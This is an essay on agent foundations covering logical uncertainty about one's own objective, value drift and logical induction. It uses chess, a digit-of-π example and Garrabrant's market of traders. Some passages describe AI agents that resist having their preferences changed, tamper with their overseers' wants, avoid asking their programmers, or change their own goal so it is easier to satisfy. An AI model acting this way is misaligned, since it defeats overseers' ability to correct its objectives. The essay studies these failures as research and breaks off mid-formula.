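# Logical uncertainty about one's own preferences, and whether a fixed objective can stay fixed

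## The question and the ideas it depends on

An agent is logically uncertain about its own preferences when it knows the exact definition of its objective but does not know what the objective recommends. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person or a chess program. Its objective, or preference, determines which outcomes it counts as better. Working out a recommendation from the definition takes reasoning, sometimes a great deal, and the agent often has to act before it has finished. The subject belongs mainly to agent foundations, a field that studies reasoning and decision-making in idealised agents, largely with future AI systems in mind. It also touches moral philosophy, where an argument can change people's minds about what to do without giving them any new facts.

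Chess is a small-scale example of the condition. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, used the chess engine Stockfish to measure how much a player gains from extra computation. Stockfish gives any position a quick score with a neural network, then refines the score by searching. It follows possible sequences of moves and replies to a chosen depth, scores the final positions, and works backward from those scores to the original position, assuming the opponent always finds the strongest reply.

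In one of their positions, Black is to move. A search to depth 1, which scores only the position right after each candidate move, selects Qxf2, which takes a pawn with the queen. A search to depth 15 finds that, with the black queen away from its king, White can then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate with queen and knight. It selects Qf5 instead, which offers a trade of queens and stops the attack.

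The board position, the rules and the scoring network were the same in both searches, and the engine received no outside information. Yet with more computing time, it preferred a different move. Did its preference change, or only its knowledge of what winning requires?

Ordinary speech allows both answers. People often use "preference" as a summary of what someone picks, and the pick certainly changed. They also say that a player wants to win, and in that sense the want was the same at both depths. The choice of words matters little in chess, but it matters more when other people depend on an agent to keep pursuing the same thing, because "it worked something out" and "it now wants something else" call for very different reactions.

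### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is an objective written as a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For chess the usual tournament scoring will do: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss. Since most actions lead to their outcomes only with some probability, standard decision theory ranks actions by expected utility. Take each outcome *o* that might follow an action *a*, multiply its utility by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

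EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose a sharp move gives a player a 50% chance of winning, 20% of drawing and 30% of losing. Its expected utility is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. For a quieter move, the chances are 40%, 50% and 10%, so its expected utility is 0.4 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.65, and the player should choose it.

Two changes could reverse that choice. The player might find a flaw in the quiet line, lowering its estimated chance of winning to 30% and raising its chance of losing to 20%. Its expected utility then drops to 0.55, below that of the sharp move. Or the player might stop caring about draws, so that a draw is worth 0 instead of ½. The sharp move then has an expected utility of 0.5 and the quiet line 0.4, with the probabilities unchanged. An onlooker sees the same switch whether the player revised a belief or the utility function.

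The formula tells an agent to work out what would happen after each available action and take the one with the most expected utility. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that this is incomplete, because it doesn't define what "would happen" means for actions the agent will not take. Chess also presents a more practical obstacle. A full tree of moves and replies would settle the value of every position, but they note that nobody can feasibly build one. A player can therefore know the exact value of every final outcome without knowing the value of their next move.

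Russek and colleagues put a number on that gap. Write *m*₁ for the move the shallow search picks, *m*₁₅ for the move the deep search picks, and U₁₅ for the deep search's estimate of how good a move is, on a scale where 1 is a certain win and 0 a certain loss. The benefit of computing is then

ΔU = U₁₅(*m*₁₅) − U₁₅(*m*₁)

ΔU is zero when both searches pick the same move, and large in the Qxf2 position. Both of its terms use the depth-15 score, so ΔU already counts the first choice as a mistake about winning rather than a different aim. Russek and colleagues take that score as the truth because Stockfish at depth 15 plays above grandmaster level, but it is a stand-in that a deeper search could in principle overturn too.

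Human players behave as if they had some sense of this quantity. Across more than 12 million online chess games, they thought for longer in positions where ΔU was larger. In games with ten minutes a side, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. Players have limited time, and they use it to think much as they might use money to buy information, even though they can already see the whole position.

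### Empirical and logical uncertainty

Those extra seconds reduce a different kind of uncertainty than an observation does. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone knows exactly which program the computer runs but not what it will output. One possible reason is that the input depends on a coin toss they did not see. Thinking will not help with that, so they have to look at the coin. This is empirical uncertainty, which means not knowing a fact that observing the world could settle.

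The other possible reason is that the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and they have not done the calculation. The definition of π already fixes the answer, so they don't need to observe anything to find it. This is logical uncertainty, which means not knowing something that already follows from what one knows, because one has not yet done the reasoning.

Most real situations involve both logical and empirical uncertainty. In the chess position, it is a logical question whether White's rook sacrifice forces checkmate, and an empirical question whether this opponent, who is short of time, will spot the sacrifice.

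Moral choices have the same mixture, but the logical part is easy to miss. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (Ben_West, 2026) describes someone who wants animals to spend fewer days in factory farms. This person knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in factory farms for each calorie they provide. Someone then points out that, taken together, these facts imply that campaigns against beef may increase the number of days animals spend in factory farms. The person has learned no new fact about farming. Ben_West describes being given an argument as being given the result of a computation one had not performed.

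The implications of an objective are what its definition entails about particular outcomes or choices, whether or not the agent has worked them out. The objective of winning already implied that Qxf2 was a bad move before either search began. Given the two facts about diet, the objective of fewer factory-farm days also implied a verdict on beef campaigns.

### Why ordinary probability has no room for it

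Assigning a probability is the natural way to handle uncertainty, and it works well for the unseen coin, but doing the same for the digit of π violates the rules of probability.

In the standard probability axioms for sentences, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, every logical truth has probability 1 and the probabilities of incompatible sentences add. Together, these axioms entail that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, because B is true whenever A is, and perhaps in other cases that can only add to its probability. This rule is harmless for claims about coins and weather, but it causes trouble because it holds for every implication, including those nobody has noticed.

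Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic by a long but finite calculation, so anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of φ. As Garrabrant and colleagues put it, a perfect probabilistic reasoner must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument gives it probability 0. A sensible person who has not done the calculation would give φ a probability of about one in ten, but this argument rules out that answer whether φ is true or false.

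The axioms assume logical omniscience, which Soares and Fallenstein define as knowing all the logical consequences of any hypothesis one entertains. They picture a box containing a complicated contraption that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. Probability theory can describe someone who does not know which contraption is in the box, but not someone who has the full blueprint and still cannot tell where the ball will come out. Anyone who has tried to follow a complicated blueprint has been in that second position.

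Routine reasoning about evidence also relies on the assumption. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, uses the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis. According to *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, finding that probability requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. A scientist who has a theory but has not yet derived its predictions cannot apply the rule as written.

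The rule also cannot handle mathematical evidence. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they could not say by how much. In standard probability theory, if the axioms settle the conjecture, its probability was 0 or 1 from the beginning, so Zhang's proof could not change it.

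The LessWrong entry includes an argument that ignoring the axioms and assigning probability 0.5 to "the googolth digit of π is odd" (a googol is 10¹⁰⁰) goes badly if the rest of logic stays in place. One of the two possibilities, odd or even, contradicts arithmetic, and in classical logic a contradiction implies anything, including that the person who takes a bet on the digit will win a billion dollars. With half the probability on each possibility, the bet looks worth at least half a billion dollars. So a workable theory also has to limit what a reasoner may conclude from a possibility that it doesn't know is impossible.

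The mathematician I. J. Good recognised the basic difficulty by 1950. One later proposal, the logical inductor, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes.

### Value drift and the fixed objective

The chess engine and the person thinking about beef each reached a new verdict by reasoning from an objective they already had. The other way to reach a new verdict is to acquire a new objective, as the player who stopped caring about draws did. Value drift is a change in the objective itself, rather than a better estimate of what the same objective implies.

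Usage elsewhere is looser. The AI Alignment Forum's short wiki entry *Value Drift* defines the term as any change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system. Its example for AI is a system that comes to interpret its goals differently as it learns. That could describe a system whose aims have shifted, but it could just as well describe Stockfish finding at depth 15 that winning requires Qf5, when its goal is still to win.

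Behaviour alone does not always distinguish the cases. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues study programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own. They define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time, and warn that a gradual shift in goals may cause only subtle changes in what the agent does. Behaviour can also change while the objective stays the same, as when the engine chose a completely different move at depth 15 than at depth 1.

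If someone has written the objective down, there is at least a definite standard to check a change against. Suppose a programmer edits an engine so that draws count as losses. The edited engine will sometimes turn down a safe draw for a gamble that the original utility function would still score as the worse choice, even with unlimited computing time. In contrast, more computation under the original function supports the switch to Qf5. For people, and for systems without an explicit utility function, it may be much less clear what the original objective was.

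A value-fixed optimiser is an agent that pursues one objective whose definition its designers intend never to change. Designers may not have to impose that constancy. Soares and Fallenstein observe that agents have, by default, an incentive to preserve their own preferences, even where these conflict with what the programmers wanted. This is because an expected-utility agent judges any rewrite of itself by its current utility function, and a future self with other aims will usually do worse by that function. The purest example in the literature is a proof-seeking machine that alters its own code only after proving that the change serves its objective.

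An optimiser with an incentive to keep its objective may still fail to keep it. A value-fixed optimiser is in the chess player's position in nearly everything it does. The definition of its objective stays the same, but its beliefs about what that definition implies keep changing. In chess, enough computation would eventually settle those beliefs, because the game tree is finite. In general, they may never be settled. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that the work of improving one's logical beliefs has no end point, since further thinking always turns up facts that the reasoner had not yet derived.

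Two questions follow. The first is how an agent can be certain of its objective but uncertain about what that objective implies, and how it should choose in that state. The second is what it takes for the objective to stay the same as the agent keeps learning mathematics, rewriting itself and building successors, if the uncertainty may never be resolved.

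## How a preference can be fixed while its implications are unknown

An agent can be sure of its objective but unsure what the objective implies if it stores the objective as a definition instead of a list of answers. A list holds a number for each outcome, which the agent only has to look up. A definition is a program or mathematical expression that determines the number, but the agent has to compute it. The agent can have the whole program in memory and still not know the number because it hasn't run the program yet.

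Suppose an agent has three possible acts and an objective that depends on the 87,653rd digit of π. Act A is worth 100 if the digit is odd and 0 if it is even, Act B has the reverse values, and Act C is worth 60 either way. Anyone can write this definition without knowing the digit, but they would have to calculate the digit to list the objective as one number for each act.

Only an agent that stores the definition of its objective, rather than a list of values, can be wrong about its own preferences. Suppose the digit is even. If an agent's list gives A the number 100, then A is worth 100 by that agent's objective, however the number got there. But if an agent stores the definition and comes to believe that A is worth 100, it is wrong by its own objective.

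### The symbol and the number

Formal logic makes the distinction sharper. Suppose an agent reasons in a standard theory of arithmetic with two added symbols: *X* for the act it will actually take and *U* for the utility that will actually result. The agent's own program defines *X*, and its objective defines *U*. Both symbols have definite values, but the agent does not know them, so it reasons with the symbols. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if *X* = C, then *U* = 60". When its time runs out, it performs the act for which it has proved the highest utility. Its preference is the definition of *U*, and its reasoning does not use the actual value of *U*.

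An agent built this way should not know those values in advance. Suppose it proves early on that *X* = B. Its theory now rules out "*X* = A", and since anything follows from a contradiction, the agent can also prove "if *X* = A, then *U* = 1,000,000". That is higher than any action's true payoff, so the agent takes A. But it had proved that it would take B, so its theory was inconsistent. A consistent agent that keeps looking for proofs therefore cannot learn its own choice before making it.

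An agent with no time to calculate the digit cannot prove what A is worth, and an unfinished proof gives it no estimate, so it needs probabilities for what the definition evaluates to. It then uses those probabilities to calculate an expected value for each act. This section assumes the agent has sensible probabilities of this kind; how it can have them is a separate problem.

### Whether to compute first

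Let *p* be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that the digit is odd. A is then worth 100*p* in expectation, B is worth 100(1 − *p*), and C is worth 60. Suppose the agent can also calculate the digit before acting, which subtracts 10 from the value it gets. It would then know which of A and B is worth 100, so calculating first is worth 90 whatever the digit is.

| Credence in "odd" | A | B | C | Compute first | Best option |
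|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 90 | Compute |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 90 | Compute |
| 0.95 | 95 | 5 | 60 | 90 | A |

At a credence of 0.5 the agent computes, because computing yields 90 and the best alternative is the safe 60. Suppose a quick program that gets the parity right 95 times in 100 then outputs "odd", and the agent sees this. Its credence rises to 0.95, and it should now take A without computing, because A's expected payoff is 95. Computing is the best choice only while the credence is between 0.1 and 0.9.

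An onlooker would see the agent pay for certainty on one occasion and gamble on another. If computing were unavailable, they would see it switch from C to A. In both cases, the definition of the objective stays the same.

The gain from computing, before any deduction for the computation itself, is 100 minus the best of the other three numbers. It is 40 at a credence of 0.5 and only 5 at 0.95. Russek and colleagues measured a similar quantity in chess, but they could calculate it afterwards from the deep search, while the agent has to estimate it beforehand.

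Standard probability theory allows only a credence of 0 or 1 here, and at either one, computing wastes 10. The statistician L. J. Savage noticed that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the problem and called it entirely general, since it concerns all logical consequence and not just digits of π.

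Savage's worry about paradox has some basis, because deciding whether to compute is itself a computation. Here it means comparing four numbers, but in a harder problem the comparison might take more effort than it is worth, and so might working out whether to make it. At some point the agent has to act on an estimate it has not checked. Its objective is no less definite as a result, but no agent can be sure it has spent the right amount of time thinking about its objective.

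### Objectives that nobody can write out

Unlike the digit agent, people mostly can't read their own objectives, and it is less obvious that those objectives are fixed at all. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that they are fixed in the sense that matters. He takes the word "right" to refer to a question that people ask without being able to state it in full, roughly "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" and about a thousand other things.

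Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, the first works out the sum of two and three, and the second works out what it will itself display. The sum has one correct answer, which the first calculator could get wrong, but any number the second displays is correct because its question is about its own output. A person who defined "right" as "whatever I end up deciding" would be like the second calculator. Someone trying to answer a moral question is like a version of the first calculator that has no access to its own circuits, so it can't print out the question it is working on.

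This matters for a machine built to do what its programmer wants. In Yudkowsky's example, the machine scores 20 for making 20 units of something the programmer wants weakly, and 60 for making 30 units of something the programmer wants strongly. If the first thing is hard to get, the machine scores higher by altering the programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it. Its instruction stays the same throughout, because the instruction refers to whatever the programmer wants, and the machine can change that.

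*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives an example suggesting that a patch can at least close this particular loophole, although Yudkowsky holds that no patch can rescue the design. In the example, an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent may have to investigate what the envelope contained, but it can't change what was written then. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write in a reward that is easy to maximise. Tying the objective to something the agent can't affect therefore closes the loophole, but the objective then includes any mistakes made when it was written, unless its definition provides for correcting them.

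The philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky whether a person whose preferences change meant something different by "should" before and after the change, or was wrong at one of those times. His example was Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that when Mary asks what she should do, her question already includes her responsiveness to those arguments. On that account, hearing them would lead her to discover an implication of her objective, whereas a drug with the same effect would replace the objective.

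I think this answer is coherent, but it moves the dispute to what counts as part of the definition.

Someone who counts only Mary's present aims as her objective would call the same change value drift. If Mary's objective were written as a program, there would be no dispute, but nobody has that program. Yudkowsky also concedes that a person might reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order, so Mary's question may have no single answer. This difficulty is most serious for objectives defined by idealised deliberation.

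### Uncertainty between rival utility functions

We can also describe the digit agent as having two candidate utility functions, one that gives A, B and C the values 100, 0 and 60, and another that gives them 0, 100 and 60. With a credence of 0.5 in each, the agent gets the same estimates as before. So is logical uncertainty about one objective just uncertainty about which objective to have?

The arithmetic is the same, but the digit agent's two candidates come from a single definition, so their numbers are in the same unit, and a fact about π determines which candidate is correct. An agent that starts with several unrelated utility functions needs some other way to put them in a common unit and to determine which one is correct.

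In a familiar problem in moral philosophy, someone torn between two moral theories can't simply average the values they assign, because nothing determines how much one unit of value in the first theory is worth in the second. In 2020 the philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr proposed an approach that doesn't compare theories. Carr's agent spreads its credence over hypotheses about what its options are worth according to the correct utility function, whichever function that is, and then maximises the expected value of that one quantity. Philosophers call this reading of "the correct utility function" *de dicto*, meaning that the description fixes the subject, as when someone bets that the winner of a race will be a grey horse without having a particular horse in mind.

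Aboodi (2022) replies in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* that the problem comes back unless the agent builds its hypotheses on one shared unit. In his successful case, Inti is deciding whether to eat a fish. If animal suffering is negligible next to human concerns, Inti values eating at 1 and abstaining at −1. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, the value of eating falls to −6. Abstaining stays at −1 because going without is equally frustrating on both hypotheses, which gives them a common unit. With equal credence in each hypothesis, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and abstaining −1, so Inti should abstain.

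The result depends on the unit. If the second hypothesis's numbers are divided by ten, it still ranks abstaining above eating, by the same proportions, but eating now comes out at 0.2 overall and abstaining at −0.55. Inti, who constructed both hypotheses, can say that this rescaling is wrong, but a person who took one set of numbers from Peter Singer and the other from W. D. Ross could not.

If "the correct utility function" means the one the digit agent's definition picks out, then the agent is estimating Carr's quantity. The agent doesn't know which function that is, but it can still make the estimate. The proposal works equally well for a person only if something determines which utility function is correct for them, as the definition does for the agent.

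### When an agent would rather not know

The other thing the digit agent has for free is a fact that settles the matter. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows what can happen without one. He studies value learners, which are agents that start with several candidate utility functions and use evidence to learn which is correct. Such an agent values an act *a* by the formula

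V(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × Σ P(*u* is correct | *w*) × *u*(*w*)

where the outer sum runs over possible worlds *w* and the inner sum over candidate utility functions *u*.

His example, taken from an Eddie Izzard sketch, is an agent split evenly between valuing cake and valuing death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which are worth 1.5 under its mixed values. If it asks, it has an even chance of making one correct cake or causing three correct deaths, which is worth 2 on average, so it asks.

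This reverses if the designer makes a small mistake in the formula and uses the agent's present credence in each utility function instead of its credence in the world where it has heard the answer. Asking is then worth only 1 and the agent stays silent, because it judges what its better-informed later self would do by the values it has now.

Part of the problem remains even when the formula is right. Suppose the agent works out in advance that the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The fault is that predicting the answer has not changed its values. Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents that behaved the same way. An agent that "knew" both its parents would tell it to become a doctor avoided them and went straight for the banker's money.

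The digit agent does not have that option. If it knows that a reliable program would return "odd", it already knows that the digit is odd, whether or not it runs the program.

### A test for drift

That observation leads to a test. An agent's present estimate of what an act is worth should equal its present expectation of its later estimate:

present estimate of *a* = E[later estimate of *a*]

For example, the quick program is right 95 times in 100. Before seeing its output, the agent puts A at 50. Afterwards, the agent will put A at either 95 or 5, with equal probability, which averages to 50. Armstrong derives the general rule for credences from the probability axioms and compares it to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says roughly that someone who knows what their future probabilities will be should adopt them now. He calls the version for values "conservation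 of expected ethics".

Suppose the agent values A at 50 today but expects to value it at 80 tomorrow. The test shows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is bad reasoning or drift. Bad reasoning could mean that the agent plans to look only at arguments for "odd", or that it is ignoring a reason it already has to favour A. Drift could happen because, for instance, its programmers are about to raise the payoff for A.

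The rule applies only to the estimate for each act. The agent's choice and the value of its best option can both change predictably, even in an agent that reasons correctly. For example, an agent that would pick C at a credence of 0.5 knows that once it learns the digit, it will pick something else and its best option will be worth 100 instead of 60.

Outside observers cannot see an agent's expectations, so they have to look for patterns across many updates. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes one method, which fits a straight line relating each change in an AI agent's belief to its previous belief. Rational updating predicts a slope of zero. A positive slope means beliefs become entrenched, and a negative slope means the agent overreacts and then has to correct its belief.

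### Why random drift passes

Suppose a hardware fault will permanently change the agent's value for A overnight, to either 100 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of π. The agent's expected later estimate is 50, the same as its present one, so it passes the test even though it will lose its original objective.

Armstrong and colleagues give a chess example in which an agent deliberately changes its own goal. A coin toss decides whether it plays White or Black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to want the other side to win instead. Making this switch doesn't change its average goal, since it has a 50% chance of ending up wanting White to win either way. The agent switches because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

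A test that looks stricter compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the result that, for a Bayesian reasoner, movement must on average equal the reduction in uncertainty. A credence that goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and back has moved by 0.08 and removed no uncertainty, and if this kept happening it would be a sign of noise or bad reasoning. But the coin also passes this test. It moves the credence from 0.5 to 0 or 1, a movement of 0.25, and reduces the agent's uncertainty from 0.25 to zero. Because the equality follows from the averaging rule itself, the test can help detect beliefs that keep moving back and forth, but not drift whose average is zero at every step.

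We still need a condition on each particular change. Armstrong derives one from a variant of the cake example, in which the agent avoids learning something even though its credences keep the right averages. He requires the averages to hold given any fact *h*, and not just overall. Let *h* be "the coin landed heads". The agent's present estimate of A, supposing that the coin lands heads, is still 50, because a coin has no bearing on π. Its later estimate in that case will be 100, so the coin fails this condition. The quick program passes, because the present estimate of A, supposing that the program returns "odd", is already 95. Armstrong warns that requiring this for every fact may be too strong to be useful.

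When someone can eventually calculate the digit, a more direct check is whether the changes brought the agent closer to the truth. At a credence of 0.5, the squared error is 0.25. Calculating the digit reduces it to zero. Following the coin makes the agent certain, but it is wrong half the time, so the average squared error rises to 0.5.

The underlying requirement, which Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceability, is that facts about the environment determine the correct reward function and the agent's actions only reveal it. Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. If the parents always agree, asking either one uncovers a fact, just as running either of two correct programs for a digit of π does. If their answers are independent, asking either parent still gives the same answer on average, but sometimes the child's goal will depend on which parent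 they ask. In a simulation of that case, the agent asked its father because he was nearer, and expected a reward of 5.2. The experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct, and by that standard the agent earned 2.45, while an agent tied to her answer from the start earned 5.0.

They also prove a result that limits what anyone can conclude from an agent's estimates alone. Any learning process that passes the averaging test can be described as learning about some set of hidden facts, with the same expected rewards. Such facts exist even for the child with independent parents, though they have to concern strange mixtures, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. So someone could describe even the overnight coin as a discovery of what A had been worth all along. The reason to reject that description is that the agent's definition refers to π and not to a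 coin.

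## Assigning probabilities to unfinished computations

The digit agent needs a credence in "the 87,653rd digit of π is odd" before it has calculated the digit. It is easy to design a program that eventually gives every provable statement probability 1. The program starts with probability 0 for every statement, searches through all possible proofs, and changes a statement's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. But until it finds the proof about this digit, it gives both "odd" and "even" probability 0, so an agent relying on it would value Acts A and B at 0 and settle for C.

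In 1967 Hacking proposed relaxing the rule that B must be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, so that it applies only once the reasoner has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle which probabilities to use before then. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explains why a single fixed assignment of probabilities won't work either. To give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, the assignment would have to identify which statements are theorems, and no program can always do that. Logical induction instead uses a sequence of assignments, one for each day of thinking, and requires them to become sensible before the proofs are found.

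### Statements as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Every statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50¢ on day *n* means the reasoner gives the statement a 50% probability that day and will buy or sell shares at that price.

Proofs come from a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of established statements each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. Bets come from traders, which are programs that each day produce a rule for how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to produce the rule grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number, such as *n*² or *n*³.

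Suppose "the digit is odd" costs 45¢ and "the digit is even" costs 40¢. At first the market treats these as two unconnected labels. A trader buys one share of each for 85¢. Before the deductive process has published anything about them, there are four possibilities:

| "Odd" | "Even" | Value of the shares | Trader's gain | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $2.00 | $1.15 | "Not both" |
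| True | False | $1.00 | $0.15 | |
| False | True | $1.00 | $0.15 | |
| False | False | $0.00 | −$0.85 | "Odd or even" |

Once the process outputs "the digit is odd or even" and "it is not both", the trader has gained 15¢ whatever the digit is. The trader needs no information about π, because it uses only the fact that the two prices should add up to a dollar. If the prices stayed the same, it could buy the same pair every day and gain 15¢ each time.

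A third statement, "1 + 1 = 2", shows what happens when a price doesn't respond to a proof. Suppose a share in the statement always costs 50¢ and a trader buys one a day. If the proof appears on day *t*, the trader has risked at most 50*t* cents by then. After that, it gains 50¢ a day, so its total gain grows without limit.

### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on a given day under every labelling of statements as true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the list published so far. Each labelling gives the trader a net worth. A trader exploits the market if these net worths, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

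This weakens an older argument for the laws of probability. If someone's credences break those laws, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, on which they lose money whatever happens. Taken literally, the argument demands logical omniscience, because a bookmaker can build a Dutch book from a single logical fact that the other person doesn't know. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks what good mathematical reasoning could consist of, if not immunity to bad bets. The criterion still requires immunity, but only to bookmakers with limited computing time, and only to gains that grow without limit. Such a bookmaker may still make a finite profit from a mistake.

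### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such prices exist for any deductive process by giving an algorithm that computes them. The algorithm lists all efficient traders and, on day *n*, considers the first *n*. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a set budget. Then it merges the traders into one, with weights that halve at each step down the list. Finally, it searches for prices at which this merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whatever is true.

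Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1, the merged trader can't gain more than a dollar in total. If any single trader gained without limit, the merged trader would too, because the budgets cap what the others can lose. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Take day 2, with two traders and the single statement "the digit is odd". At a price of *p* dollars, one trader orders 0.6 − *p* shares, so it buys below 60¢ and sells above. The other orders 0.9 − *p*. If the 60¢ trader comes first on the list, the merged order is

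½ × (0.6 − *p*) + ¼ × (0.9 − *p*) = 0.525 − 0.75*p*

which is zero when *p* is 0.70. At 70¢, the 90¢ trader buys exactly what the 60¢ trader sells, so the merged trader holds nothing and can gain nothing. If the digit then proves to be odd, the 90¢ trader's profit raises the limit on its later orders, and the 60¢ trader loses part of its budget. Prices come to reflect the traders that have been right. *Market Logic I*, a later variant, simplifies the bookkeeping by fixing the total money in the economy at $1, so that a trader's wealth in cents is its percentage of the whole.

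Each order has to vary continuously with the prices. The statement "my price today is below 50¢" shows why. It is true if its price is below 50¢, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance their orders. With continuous orders there is always a balancing price, and for statements like this one it approaches 50¢. An agent that predicts its own beliefs will come across such statements, and a logical inductor can price them without contradiction.

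### An unevaluated utility as a variable

So far the market has assigned prices to statements, but an agent needs to estimate a number, the utility of an outcome. Suppose a utility function is a program U that always halts and returns a number between 0 and 1. Anyone can write the statement "U(*o*) is greater than 0.5" for any outcome *o* by copying the program's text, however long the program would take to run.

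Garrabrant and colleagues call an expression such as U(*o*) a logically uncertain variable, meaning a formula that has exactly one value according to the axioms. One of their examples is "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, 0 otherwise". The value of Act A is also a logically uncertain variable. If the digit agent's scale of 0 to 100 is shrunk to 0 to 1, the value is 1 if the digit is odd and 0 if it is even. Abram Demski has since proposed using such variables in place of utility functions.

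The expectation of a variable X on day *n* is the average price of *n* statements about how large X is:

E*ₙ*(X) = (1/*n*) × Σ P*ₙ*("X > *i*/*n*"), for *i* from 0 to *n* − 1

On day 4 the thresholds are 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. If the statements that X exceeds them cost 90¢, 70¢, 40¢ and 20¢, the expectation is 0.55, or 55 on the digit agent's scale. The precision improves each day as the thresholds get closer together.

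An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1. A more obvious method, multiplying the lower end of each interval by the probability that X lies in it and adding the results, can give a total above 1. A reasoner that has not yet worked out that X has only one value might be certain that X lies in all four quarters at once. The total would then be 0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.5, which is more than any outcome can be worth.

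For Act A, X exceeds each threshold exactly when the digit is odd. Once the prices reflect this, the expectation is the price of "the digit is odd", the same 100*p* that the digit agent used. The market can also handle empirical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest reserving some basic statements for webcam readings, so that one set of prices would cover both what the agent will see and what its utility program will return.

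### What the theorems guarantee

The price of each statement converges to a single value. If a price kept falling below 40¢ and rising above 60¢ forever, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20¢ each round. Expectations converge too, so an agent's estimate of the value its objective assigns to an outcome may change many times, but it can't swing back and forth by a fixed amount forever.

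The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the ordinary laws of probability. This brings back the logical omniscience that made standard probability theory unusable, but only in the limit of a process that never ends.

The program that waits for proofs also gets theorems right in the limit, but it can't learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow utility program only ever returns 0, ½ or 1. This can be proved from the axioms for each outcome separately, by running the program, but not for all outcomes at once. Let statement *n* be "the utility of outcome *n* is 0, ½ or 1". Because these statements are quick to write down, a logical inductor's price for statement *n* on day *n* approaches $1, even if the proof will take thousands of days longer. Otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced statements and collect $1 for each one when its proof arrived. Garrabrant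 and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking the unproved claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan. After enough of them had turned out to be true, Hardy could trust new ones without a proof.

The inductor also learns how statements are related. The prices of "the utility is 0", "it is ½" and "it is 1" approach a total of $1 before it is clear which is true. If no efficient method can find a pattern in a sequence of statements, their prices approach the frequency with which such statements are true. If the parity of remote digits of π is unpredictable in this sense, "odd" gets about 50%. This supports the digit agent's starting credence of 0.5, though the theorem concerns an infinite sequence of increasingly hard digits and guarantees nothing about the 87,653rd.

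The result that bears most directly on value drift relates present expectations to future ones. Let *f*(*n*) be some day after *n*. Then

E*ₙ*(X*ₙ*) ≈ E*ₙ*(E*_f*₍*ₙ*₎(X*ₙ*))

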